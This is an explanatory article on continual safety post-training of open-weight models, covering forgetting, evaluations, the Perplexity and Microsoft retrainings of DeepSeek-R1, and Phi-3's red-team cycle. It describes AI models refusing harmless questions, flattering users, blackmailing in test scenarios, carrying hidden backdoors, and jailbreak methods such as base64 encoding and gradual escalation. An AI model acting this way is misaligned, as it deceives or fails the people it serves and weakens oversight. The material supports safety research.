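# Continual post-training of open-source language models for safety and alignment

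## Post-training, open models, and what makes the training continual

Continual post-training updates a language model in a planned series of training rounds, each of which must add something to the model's behavior while preserving what earlier rounds taught. This matters for safety because developers train most of a chatbot's safe behavior late, and further training can undo it. Such behavior includes refusing to help with a poisoning and correcting a user who is wrong. When a model is open, anyone who has downloaded it can do this further training, not only the company that built it.

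"Safety" in this literature covers both harm that a model helps people do and harm that it does itself when acting through software. "Alignment" is the wider aim of making a model's behavior match what people intend and value. Researchers use the two words loosely and often together.

### From base model to assistant

A language model consists of weights, which are billions of numbers, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn a text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, developers adjust the weights until the model gives high probability to the tokens that really do come next in an enormous collection of books, websites and papers. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Beyond Static Models*, write the quantity that this training makes as small as possible as

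L = −(1/T) Σₜ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where T is the length of the text and wₜ is the token at position t. The result is a base model, which can continue a text and do little else. A question typed into it may produce five more questions, because web pages are full of lists of questions.

Post-training is all the training after pretraining, and it is meant to shape how the model behaves. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers, using the same kind of loss as in pretraining. A safety example might pair a request for malware with a polite refusal.

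Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to one prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other:

L = −E log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of it from before this stage, σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how sharply the loss changes. Chen and colleagues print a shorter version without π₀. The frozen copy makes the loss depend on how far the model has moved from its starting point, which is relevant to what training preserves.

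In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training raises the probability of those that earn a high reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model trained on people's comparisons of answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests. This training is on-policy, meaning the model learns from text it has just generated, whereas SFT normally uses text from other sources.

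Olmo 3, a model family from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), went through all of these steps in public. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, midtraining on 100 billion, a stage of training on long documents, and then SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order. Midtraining comes between the bulk of pretraining and post-training. The model still learns to predict the next token, but from a smaller and more carefully chosen collection of text. Ai2 deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in that collection, so the border between making a base model and making an assistant is less sharp than the names suggest.

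According to the report, the base stages for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model ran for about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, and post-training ran for about 9 days. At two dollars per chip-hour, the whole process would have cost $2.75 million. Starting from the finished weights avoids nearly all of that cost, which is a large part of why far more people train open models further than build their own.

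### What "open" means, and why anyone can continue

Many models called "open source" would not meet the software definition of the term, so the narrower terms "open-weight" and "fully open" are more useful. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3 or OpenAI's gpt-oss. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. Ettinger and colleagues count Olmo, Marin and Apertus as fully open. They also note that Alibaba never released the base model behind Qwen 3 32B, so outsiders have only the finished model to work from.

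Developers can train a model further with only its weights, but they also need its training data to mix old examples into a new round or to find which examples caused a fault. Ai2 reports that Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, used the fully open Olmo pipeline to trace a loss of safety to individual preference pairs.

Training an open model further requires its weights, a dataset and standard software, but technically not the developer's permission. It need not require much hardware either. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, with perhaps a few million parameters for a model of several billion. Companies with closed models sometimes sell fine-tuning as a service, but they keep the weights and can withdraw the fine-tuned model.

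Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can switch off any filter outside an open-weight model and fine-tune away the refusals inside it. People have already published thousands of text models with the safeguards trained out. The researchers think enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so technical defenses can only make them harder to remove.

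A developer also cannot take back an open model after releasing it. After OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI returned to the previous version. OpenAI cannot do this with its open model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

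The same access lets outsiders repair a model. Microsoft, for instance, retrained the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and published its own version. According to a company press release, *Alice Collaborates with Inflection AI and AI21* (Business News This Week, October 2026), Inflection AI fine-tuned one of Nvidia's Nemotron models on data from Alice, a firm that supplies simulated attacks. The aim was to make the model less flattering and less likely to feed an unhealthy attachment over long conversations. The companies' own figures, which describe the model after a single round of fine-tuning, put the gain in its "alignment score" at 30% and unnecessary refusals at 1.6%.

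### One round or many

One-off fine-tuning is a single round of further training on one dataset, with no plan for later rounds. If θ₀ stands for the weights at the start and D₁ for the new data, then

θ₁ = Train(θ₀, D₁)

and the developer usually checks only whether θ₁ does the new task. Continual post-training repeats the step and adds two obligations:

θₖ = Train(θₖ₋₁, Dₖ + Rₖ), followed by tests of every earlier property

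where Dₖ is the new data of round k and Rₖ is what the developer has retained from earlier rounds. Replay is the name for mixing such retained examples into a later round. Some methods leave Rₖ empty and protect the old behavior by other means, such as a penalty on changing weights that seemed important for it. The tests are the part that no version of continual post-training can do without, because a developer who does not look for a loss has no grounds for claiming that nothing was lost.

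| | One-off fine-tuning | Continual post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | One | Several, in a planned order |
| Data kept | Usually nothing from earlier training | Earlier examples, or another record of earlier behavior, such as the old model's answers |
| What the developer tests | The new task, perhaps with a general benchmark | The new property and all those from earlier rounds |
| When the developer rejects an update | The new task has not improved enough | The new property falls short, or an old one drops below a limit set beforehand |
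| Who is responsible | Whoever ran the round | A team that keeps the tests and the data and can refuse a round; with open weights, its control stops at other people's copies |

Real projects fall somewhere between the columns. The ordinary pipeline of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning is already a sequence, and Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat it as one in the survey *Continual Learning in Transition*. They write that each round of updating can erode what earlier rounds established, so forgetting should be measured across the whole pipeline rather than at any single step. Many developers are more optimistic. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) describes their assumption as an implicit bet that every step adds coding, mathematics, tool use or safety without eroding the model's broad knowledge of the world.

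### Catastrophic forgetting

The reason to doubt that bet is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learned behavior when a network is trained on something new. In 1989 the cognitive scientists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on the sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1, and the same sums in reverse order, until it answered them all correctly. Then they trained it on the sums with two. After a single pass through the new sums, the network could no longer answer the old ones properly. The new training had changed the weights that stored the old sums, and it included no old examples to counteract those changes.

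Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a modern version of this experiment in *ACLArena*. They took a base model through four stages of post-training and retested every skill after each: competition mathematics, answering questions with a search tool, serving customers in a simulated shop with up to fifteen tools, and following precise instructions. Their main scores, in percent, were these:

| Model | Mathematics | Search | Shop | Instructions |
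|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.46 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| After mathematics | 25.83 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| After search | 23.33 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| After shop | 6.04 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| After instructions | 10.21 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |

The search stage reduced mathematics performance only slightly. The shop stage then lowered it below that of the untrained base model and erased nearly all of the gain in search. The last stage partly restored both skills, although it trained neither. Each of the four stages improved the skill it trained, so a developer who tested only the newest skill would have missed the losses in the others.

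Researchers summarize such a table with a forgetting rate. Chen and colleagues calculate it by subtracting the model's final score on each earlier task from its best score on that task, then averaging the differences. For the model above, the losses are 15.6 points in mathematics, 11.7 in search and 4.4 in the shop, an average of 10.6. If Wang and colleagues had stopped after the shop stage, the average would have been 25.2. The rate depends heavily on when researchers measure it. It also hides differences between tasks, since the final model had lost about 60% of its best mathematics score and 13% of its best shop score.

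The result can also depend on the order of the training rounds. Chen and colleagues compared seven training methods on T5-Large, an older model. With plain sequential training, the average final score on one set of tasks was 34.5 in one order and 55.8 in another.

None of the four skills in *ACLArena* is a safety property. Wang and colleagues place safety training after the last stage, just before deployment, which makes sense for a company that controls any later training. With an open-weight model, someone else may well fine-tune it after that, and safety would then be a skill learned before further training, as search was before the shop stage. Hou and colleagues cite a benchmark called TRACE in which training on a series of new tasks eroded safety alignment, along with general ability and instruction following.

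Zheng and colleagues found that part of the measured loss is spurious, which is a reason to use the word "forgetting" carefully. The knowledge is still in the network, but the model no longer readily applies it to the task, a problem developers can fix. This is only partly reassuring for safety, because even if a short round of training can restore a lost refusal, people are using a model without it in the meantime.

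To see how far an update has moved a model, researchers often use KL divergence (for Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, who introduced it). It compares two sets of probabilities, P and Q, over the same possible outputs y:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y)/Q(y) )

Suppose a model refuses a certain request with probability 0.95 and complies with probability 0.05, and an update changes these to 0.80 and 0.20. The divergence of the new model from the old one is 0.8 × ln(0.80/0.95) + 0.2 × ln(0.20/0.05), or about 0.14. It would be zero if the probabilities had not changed. Swapping old and new gives about 0.09, so researchers have to specify the direction. For whole answers, they compute the divergence at each token and add up the results. Wang and colleagues do this on text that the new model writes, with the previous stage's model as the reference, and train the new model to keep the sum small.

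According to Hou and colleagues, Shenfeld and others found that the amount of forgetting depends on this divergence, measured on the new task. However, measuring divergence is a poor substitute for testing a model's safety by asking it harmful questions. The average over ordinary prompts can stay low while the answers to a few dangerous ones change completely. Safety training is also supposed to change the model, and the divergence cannot be used to distinguish an improvement from a loss.

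### Three uses of "continual"

Papers with "continual" and "safety" in the title often have different problems in view.

Some researchers treat safety as an existing skill that a model should keep. They start with a model that already refuses harmful requests and ask how many of those refusals remain after a user fine-tunes it for mathematics or coding. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) takes this view and tests established methods for preventing forgetting, as does *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which starts from the observation that organizations have to keep adapting their models to new uses and new knowledge. Each adaptation puts alignment at risk, even when the data are harmless. Further training on harmless data with no intent to weaken safety is called benign fine-tuning.

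Other work treats safety as the new skill and general ability as the thing to protect. The alignment tax is the general ability that a model loses through safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) proposes a training rule that removes the part of each safety update that would interfere with general ability. Microsoft AI seems to have had the same worry with MAI-Thinking-1. Wang and colleagues describe the final stage of its training as a light round of reinforcement learning for safety, style and fewer needless refusals, with some science and coding problems kept in the mix to preserve reasoning.

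The third and most literal use refers to safety work that developers repeat on a deployed model. Chen and colleagues write that alignment is "no longer a one-off post-training step" once policies, fields of use and user communities change. Regulators write new rules and testers find new failures, and rerunning the whole pipeline for each correction is impractical. Their general recipe takes the loss for the current preferences and adds a penalty for moving away from behavior approved in earlier rounds. They consider this the least studied branch of the field, and they found no benchmark for cases where new norms conflict with old ones.

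A result that is good under one of these readings may be bad under another. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records wants the model's refusals to stay the same, but if the developer has just revised its policy on medical questions, unchanged refusals mean that the update failed.

The word "continual" has other meanings in two neighboring fields. Continued pre-training updates what a model knows by training it on more raw text, such as recent news or legal documents, with the original next-token loss. Learning after deployment happens while a system is in use. Hou and colleagues require that such learning persist, so writing something down that changes later answers counts, but thinking longer about one question does not. Often the weights do not change. An agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with software tools, may instead store facts in an external memory or save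 code as skills it can reuse. These additions can change how safely a system behaves, but there is no round of training to run the tests before.

### What counts as safety, and how to test for it

"Safety" covers several separate properties. Training for one can leave another unchanged or make it worse, so each needs its own test after every training round.

- Refusing harmful requests. Testers send a fixed list of requests and count the share that the model carries out, the attack success rate. Lower is better. The rate means little without the number of tries. The second 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, puts the success of sophisticated attackers at about half when they have ten attempts. If the attempts were independent of each other, that would correspond to under 7% for a single one.

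- Not refusing harmless requests. Here the list consists of innocent questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, and the score is the share that the model turns down. Without this second list, a model that refuses everything would look perfectly safe.

- Answering on censored topics. Testers ask about matters that a government restricts and sort the replies: a factual answer, an evasion, or the official line. This calls for a judgment about what a factual answer would be, which the testers have to write down beforehand.

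- Honesty. Some tests ask for facts, while others check whether the model gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) followed a test of flattery through the stages of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The rate at which the model simply agreed with users more than doubled in the DPO stage and stayed high through RLVR. Most of the blame seems to lie with pairs in which a large model had written the preferred answer and a tiny one the rejected answer. They were neutral data, with no lesson in flattery that a reader would notice.

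- Not blackmailing or deceiving when acting as an agent. The testers invent a situation, for example a company whose mailbox the model can read and whose managers plan to replace it, and count the runs in which it threatens or misleads someone. Developers have measured blackmail in this way and tried to train it out. The rates depend a good deal on how the testers wrote the scene.

- Absence of hidden triggers. A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is a phrase or circumstance that switches on harmful behavior in an otherwise normal model. Testers compare the model's answers with and without a suspected trigger, and they can only do so for triggers they think of. Casper and colleagues see a particular exposure in open models, which often pass through many hands, any one of which could plant such a thing and leave it hard to say who is accountable.

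- Tamper resistance, or how well a safety property survives deliberate attempts to train it away. The testers play the attacker and fine-tune the model on harmful examples, and they record how much data and computing it takes before the attack success rate climbs. Casper and colleagues report that leaving whole fields of dangerous science out of the training data seems to give lasting protection, whereas filtering for simple tendencies such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests does not. That is a warning for post-training, which deals mostly in tendencies.

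Some of these aims conflict. Training on more refusals tends to make a model refuse harmless questions too, and a model trained to discuss censored subjects may become less cautious about dangerous ones if the data do not separate the two carefully. Tamper resistance that prevents anyone from training away a model's refusals would also make it hard for an outsider to correct a model that refuses the wrong things.

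A dispute over whose values a model should carry underlies the technical conflicts. Some developers write down the values and priorities they train a model to follow in a document called a constitution, while others leave them implicit in the data. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it argued in *Open weights and AI for all* that building on American models is "effectively a bet on American innovation and values". The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, makes the reverse point in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, noting that the firms behind Qwen and DeepSeek are subject to Beijing's laws and content rules.

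Both texts promote American releases, and one comes from a company that offers models. But they correctly note that a widely used open model carries its maker's choices into other people's products. An American company may find fault with behavior that a Chinese regulator regards as compliant, and it can train that behavior out because it has access to the weights. Chen and colleagues accordingly distinguish forgetting, where a model loses a norm it used to follow, from conflict, where two norms in force cannot both be satisfied. Most existing methods deal only with forgetting, and helping a model retain norms does not determine which one should take precedence in a conflict.

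### Two meanings of "the gain persists"

Suppose a developer gives a model safety training and then trains it on a new task. Saying that the safety gain persisted can mean that the model still scores high on safety, or that it still scores higher than a control, a copy that had the same later training but skipped the safety training. The difference between the model's score and the control's is the advantage over control.

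The numbers below are invented to show how the two meanings come apart. They give the share of harmful requests that a model refuses.

| Invented example | Before the later training | After the later training |
|---|---|---|
| Case A, treated model | 90% | 89% |
| Case A, control | 60% | 88% |
| Case B, treated model | 90% | 60% |
| Case B, control | 60% | 30% |

In case A, the absolute score holds, but the advantage shrinks from 30 points to 1. The later training evidently taught refusals by itself, so the original safety training added almost nothing to the final model's safety. In case B, the advantage is 30 points before and after the later training. A paper could truthfully report that the effect persisted, but a company that released the treated model would be releasing one that carries out four in ten harmful requests.

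People choosing between training methods need a control to tell what the safety training contributed, while those deciding whether to publish the weights need the absolute score and a minimum score for release. Reporting both the comparison with the control and the absolute score takes more compute, because the control must also go through the later training.

Either claim holds only for the kinds of later training that researchers have tested. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studies the effect of text about AI that a model sees before post-training. In this study, persistence means an advantage over the control. The study copied Olmo 3's post-training, with 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 DPO pairs, but left out RLVR. Its results therefore apply to a model that has been through imitation and preference training, and don't show what effect reinforcement learning would have had.

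## DeepSeek-R1 retrained once, by Perplexity and by Microsoft

In early 2025, two American companies, Microsoft and the search firm Perplexity, each gave the open-weight Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 one more round of training. Both wanted the model to answer questions that the Chinese government treats as sensitive. Microsoft also wanted it to refuse more requests that could help someone do harm.

R1 is a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model that writes out a chain of thought before its final answer. For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,030 English questions that R1 censored, after removing any that three American models flagged as unsafe. In 97% of cases, R1 skipped its reasoning and recited a positive statement about China. In the rest, it apologized and declined. The censorship was in the weights, so it also affected people who ran the model on their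 own machines. Yet R1 readily summarized and translated articles that censors had deleted from the Chinese internet. It could evidently handle the subjects, so the two companies mostly had to change how it responded to direct questions.

On ordinary safety, R1 had the opposite fault. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found that R1 gave about ten times as many unsafe responses as OpenAI's o3-mini, often in more detail than the request called for.

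### Perplexity's R1 1776

Perplexity released its version, R1 1776, on 18 February 2025, as TestingCatalog reported in *Perplexity AI unlocks R1 1776 for developers with open source release*. The name stands for freedom of information. The company also had a commercial reason to retrain the model, since a search service is of little use to an investor if it won't discuss how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect Nvidia's share price.

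Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* relays the company's account of its data. Perplexity listed about 300 censored topics and built a classifier to recognize questions about them. It then searched its users' prompts for such questions, keeping only those from users who had given permission for training and filtering out personal data. This produced about 40,000 prompts. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* notes that the company did not disclose where the answers and chains of thought came from, which is a serious gap because the model learned from these answers.

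Perplexity assembled a test set of more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and other language models judged how often a model evaded a question or gave an overly sanitized reply, according to Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*. The company published exact figures for a smaller model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. In Perplexity's *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B*, that model's "China Censorship" score falls from 80.53 to 0.2 after retraining. Perplexity also reported that performance in mathematics and reasoning remained on par with the original. Its card describes no test on harmful requests.

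Outside tests of R1 1776 have given less uniform results. Naseh and colleagues put all 10,030 of their questions to it and found no censored answers. On 600 of the questions, they also compared its answers with those the original R1 gave when they used prompting to get around its censorship. Two OpenAI models judged factual accuracy. One preferred the original R1's answer in 58% of cases and the other in 62.5%. In one example, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The margin deserves some caution because the judges were language models and the researchers were promoting their own prompting method as a cheaper alternative to retraining. Still, counting refusals is not enough to evaluate a retrained model, since it can stop evading a question and answer it wrongly instead.

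In March 2025, a pseudonymous developer, xlr8harder, tested R1 1776 on 50 politically sensitive requests and found another problem. The model refused many of them when he put them in Chinese, according to BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds*. He suspected that the model's new behavior had not carried over from one language to another.

The way Perplexity was running the model may be part of the explanation. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested the 70-billion-parameter version both at the 16-bit precision in which Perplexity had released it and after rounding its weights to 8 bits, a common step called quantization that makes a model cheaper to run. The 8-bit model refused ten groups of topics, none of which the 16-bit model refused. Perplexity's paid service behaved like the 8-bit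 model, and an engineer there confirmed that the company had tested one version and deployed the other. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025.

This matters for any claim that a change in values will last, because rounding involves no new data or training and isn't meant to alter what a model will discuss. If it could bring the censorship back, the single round of retraining had probably left much of the old behavior in place, with only a small change in the weights suppressing it.

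### Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1

Microsoft's version followed in April, and GitHub made it available to developers on the 17th (GitHub, 2025). Microsoft trained it on two sets of examples that taught nearly opposite behaviors.

The larger set held about 350,000 examples in many languages on what Microsoft called topics with reported biases. According to the company's announcement, Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues made it by collecting and filtering keywords on blocked topics, turning each keyword into several questions, and translating the questions. The smaller set held 110,000 "safety and non-compliance" examples from Tülu 3, a public collection of post-training data from Ai2. These came from the datasets CoCoNot, which covers requests that a model should not simply comply with, and WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, which contain harmful requests, some of them disguised.

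The original R1 wrote the reasoning and the answers for both sets, according to Microsoft's catalog page, *MAI-DS-R1*. Hassan and colleagues add that internal Microsoft models helped with the blocked topics. R1 already assigns a high probability to text it wrote, so training on that text probably changes the rest of the model less than training on text from another source. However, R1 avoided the political questions and complied with many of the harmful ones, so most of its first attempts would have reinforced the wrong behavior. Microsoft must have steered or selected the outputs, but it does not describe how.

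Microsoft then tested the original model, Perplexity's version and its own on 3,300 prompts about blocked topics in 11 languages, 320 queries from HarmBench (a public collection of harmful requests), and a range of reasoning benchmarks. The model card shows the harm results only as charts, but the catalog page gives the numbers.

| Microsoft's test | DeepSeek-R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
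| Prompts on blocked topics answered | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Relevance of the answers, from 0 to 4 | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |
| HarmBench: harmful final answers | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |
| HarmBench: harmful reasoning | 39.4% | 32.5% | 13.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.7% | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 73.3% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| School mathematics in Chinese (MGSM) | 88.0% | 79.6% | 90.0% |
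| Code completion (LiveCodeBench) | 26.0% | 20.0% | 54.0% |

Microsoft's documents contain two slips about the first row. On the model card, Microsoft writes that MAI-DS-R1 "blocked 99.3% of samples", but it is clear from the context that the model answered them. In the announcement, Microsoft reports a 2.2 times improvement over R1, although 99.3% is about 3.2 times R1's 30.7%.

### What the single round changed

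The two retrained models are practically level on blocked topics, differing by 0.2 percentage points, or about seven prompts in 3,300. Microsoft bases its claim to have done better on the relevance score. Hassan and colleagues think R1 1776 lost points for template-like answers that were factual but did not always address the question. An internal Microsoft model gave the scores, and its instructions concerned relevance, so Microsoft has no published figure for whether the new answers are true. Naseh and colleagues had found problems with the truth of R1 1776's answers. Microsoft also does not specify whether it kept the test topics out of the training data.

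The two models differ more clearly in how often they gave harmful answers. MAI-DS-R1 did so less than half as often as the original. R1 1776 did so slightly more often, though the difference is only 13 queries and could be chance. When Microsoft asked for a romance-scam script, for example, R1 1776 wrote one scene by scene, with replies to the victim's doubts, below a disclaimer that it was for educational purposes. MAI-DS-R1 declined and offered advice on recognizing such scams.

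"Less than half" needs some unpacking, however, because HarmBench counts copyright violations as harm. The published rates correspond to 141 harmful answers from R1 and 67 from MAI-DS-R1, with 80 of the 320 queries asking for protected text such as the lyrics of "Piano Man". Of the 74 harmful answers that the retraining eliminated, 39 were of this kind. Leaving copyright out, the rate fell from about 34% to 19%, a reduction of roughly two fifths. The results by subject are also uneven:

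| Harmful final answers | DeepSeek-R1 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 75.0% | 26.3% |
| Illegal activities | 18.9% | 1.9% |
| Chemical and biological threats | 35.7% | 14.3% |
| Misinformation | 50.0% | 31.5% |
| Cybercrime | 51.9% | 38.5% |

The retrained model is safer than R1 but still unsafe, because it assists with more than a third of cybercrime requests. Microsoft adds a separate content filter by default, but only on its hosted service.

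Even so, Microsoft's retraining made the model answer far more political questions and far fewer harmful ones, so the model had not simply become more or less compliant overall. The 110,000 Tülu examples are the obvious explanation for the drop in harmful answers, since Perplexity described nothing similar in its data. But the comparison is not controlled, because the two companies' datasets also differed in size, source and the authorship of the answers, and Microsoft did not publish a version trained without the safety examples.

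General ability largely survived both retrainings. Much of Microsoft's table supports Perplexity's claim that its retraining left reasoning intact, with one clear exception: Perplexity's model dropped 8.4 points on school mathematics in Chinese. Perplexity could easily have missed this, because the benchmarks reproduced in *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, from *The Batch*'s publisher DeepLearning.AI, were all in English (MMLU, DROP, MATH-500 and AIME 2024). MAI-DS-R1 shows no comparable loss. Its code-completion score doubled, even though its retraining included no coding. Microsoft capped the length of responses on that benchmark, so the model may have learned to finish its reasoning sooner.

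Microsoft reported no results on needless refusals, a likely side effect of the Tülu examples. Independent tests of MAI-DS-R1 might have settled whether this happened, but none seem to have appeared.

### No test of later training, and no second round

Microsoft recommends MAI-DS-R1 on its model card as a base for further fine-tuning, and suggests mathematics tutors, coding assistants and research tools. It published no test of whether the model still answers the political questions or refuses the harmful ones after such training, although benign fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Perplexity published no such test for its model either, and that model's page already lists 11 fine-tuned and 12 quantized models derived from it. Microsoft also released quantized weights, but gave no separate safety figures for them.

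As of October 2026, neither company appears to have published a second round of retraining. In a December 2025 data summary, Microsoft (2025) says that it last collected data in March 2025 and is not collecting more to update the model. Two days after that summary, the last provider offering MAI-DS-R1 through the marketplace OpenRouter stopped serving it, according to OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1*. Microsoft then developed its own reasoning model instead of continuing from MAI-DS-R1, and Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) stresses that the company does not train on other laboratories' outputs. Neither retrained model ever had a plan for repeated updates like the one at Base Labs, another developer.

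DeepSeek continued to release new weights. Its March 2025 update of V3, the general model on which it had built R1, was more evasive on sensitive questions than the original V3, according to data from the testing project SpeechMap reported in China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025). DeepSeek updated R1 itself in May. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* later described that version and two newer open models, one from Alibaba and one from MiniMax, as heavily censored, with honesty scores below 30%. Perplexity's and Microsoft's retraining did not affect any of these models, because it changed only the two companies' own copies of one R1 release.

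Other developers can also retrain the same weights toward the opposite values. DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version designed to satisfy China's speech rules, avoids controversial topics almost 100% of the time in ordinary use, according to its maker. Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Model Nearly 100% Successful at Avoiding Controversial Topics* reports that this figure falls to 40% when users disguise their questions as challenges or role-play. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) concludes from R1's case that its censorship was neither a removable layer over a neutral model nor a permanent part of it. Few groups have the resources to retrain a model this large, and Naseh and colleagues say that academic laboratories do not. This may also be why the most detailed tests of these models come from a company that made one of them.

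## Repeated rounds of safety training: Phi-3 and Base Labs

Microsoft put its Phi-3 family of small models through several rounds of safety training about a year before it retrained DeepSeek-R1 once to make MAI-DS-R1. The Phi-3 models are open-weight, with 3.8, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the smallest can run on a phone. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker et al., 2024) describes a "break-fix" cycle, in which one team looks for ways to make a model misbehave and another trains the faults out. Base Labs, the research arm of a company that runs open models for other businesses, now plans to update other developers' models repeatedly.

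### The break-fix cycle

Microsoft began with public collections of safety examples, including one that Anthropic released in 2022, and improved some of them by having GPT-4 write new answers. It mixed the safety examples with ordinary preference data for both SFT and DPO.

The training team produced several candidate models from different mixtures of data, ran automated tests of safety and general quality on every checkpoint, and sent only the most promising to human testers. In one of the main automated tests, GPT-4 played a hostile user over several turns and also graded the answers.

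Microsoft's AI Red Team, which is independent of the trainers, attacked the shortlisted models to find their faults. Its testers played two kinds of user. The low-skilled user simply asked for harmful content, in a single message or over a conversation of five or eight turns. The more capable user hid the request in an encoding such as base64, pasted in a well-known jailbreak (a prompt written to get around safety training), or started with innocent questions and escalated gradually. Software generated and scored most of the attacks, and people checked the scores.

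Microsoft then used the test scores and the red team's findings to decide what to train next. It wrote new examples for the reported faults, turned them into SFT answers or DPO pairs depending on which worked better, and repeated the process. The red team also found problems that no benchmark would have revealed, such as times when the model made people uncomfortable or seemed likely to lead them to trust it too much.

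Haider and colleagues say only that they ran "several" rounds. On prompts that the red team had used, the finished models gave 75% fewer harmful responses on average than the models without safety training. The prompts were written to provoke harm, so both sets of models gave harmful responses more often than they would to ordinary users.

This result is better evidence that the training worked as a whole than that repeating it helped. Haider and colleagues write that the cycle dealt with many more risks than a single fine-tuning job typically can, but they compare only the start and the end. They did not train a model once on all the accumulated data, so a reader cannot tell how much the extra rounds contributed. The test prompts also came from the team whose findings had shaped the training data, and they do not say whether the trainers had seen those prompts. Part of the improvement may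 therefore come from fixing particular failures that were already known.

There is still a good argument for repeating safety training. Some failures appear only after the first round, when attackers look for ways around it, so developers can collect examples only then and use them in a second round. However, the benefit is limited to the failures that testers look for, and Phi-3's testers looked only in English.

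Safety training also made the models refuse harmless questions. Haider and colleagues measured this with XSTest, a set of 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones, some of which sound dangerous. Their published rates correspond to these counts:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused, of 200 | Harmless prompts refused, of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (Microsoft's previous model) | 3 | 1 |
| Phi-3-mini | 150 | 58 |
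| Phi-3-small | 193 | 66 |
| Phi-3-medium | 158 | 31 |
| Gemma 7B (Google) | 191 | 54 |
| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 163 | 6 |

The paper describes Llama 3 as slightly better than Phi-3-medium. That is fair for harmful prompts, but Phi-3-medium refused five times as many harmless prompts as Llama 3 did. Several rounds of safety training had evidently not removed this side effect, although the team was measuring it. A red team that reports only harmful answers will keep supplying examples of things to refuse, so a break-fix cycle also needs someone to report needless refusals as faults.

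### Earlier loops, and the Phi models that followed

Repeated preference training was already established by then. In 2022, Anthropic researchers described collecting new human comparisons roughly every week, adding them to the old ones, and training a new reward model and a new assistant on the combined data. Meta trained five successive versions of Llama 2-Chat (2023) and encountered forgetting. It trained the third version only on answers sampled from the second, and the model became worse at writing rhyming verse. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions back into the training data, a form of replay.

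In its account, Microsoft does not say whether each round started from the previous round's weights or from the base model with a larger dataset. Restarting from the base model takes more compute than continuing, but it avoids forgetting between rounds because the model learns from all the data together. If training continues from the last checkpoint, rerunning the old tests is essential to detect forgetting.

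In August 2024 Microsoft released Phi-3.5, which handles more languages than Phi-3. Haider and colleagues reran the automated conversations with GPT-4 in English, which allows a comparison between the smallest model of each generation. Lower scores are better on every measure.

| Automated test in English | Phi-3-mini | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Answers unsupported by the given text, from 0 to 4 | 0.603 | 0.459 |
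| Reproducing protected content | 24.0% | 24.3% |
| Continuing harmful text | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Summarizing harmful text | 10.0% | 11.9% |
| Giving in to jailbreaks | 12.3% | 11.9% |

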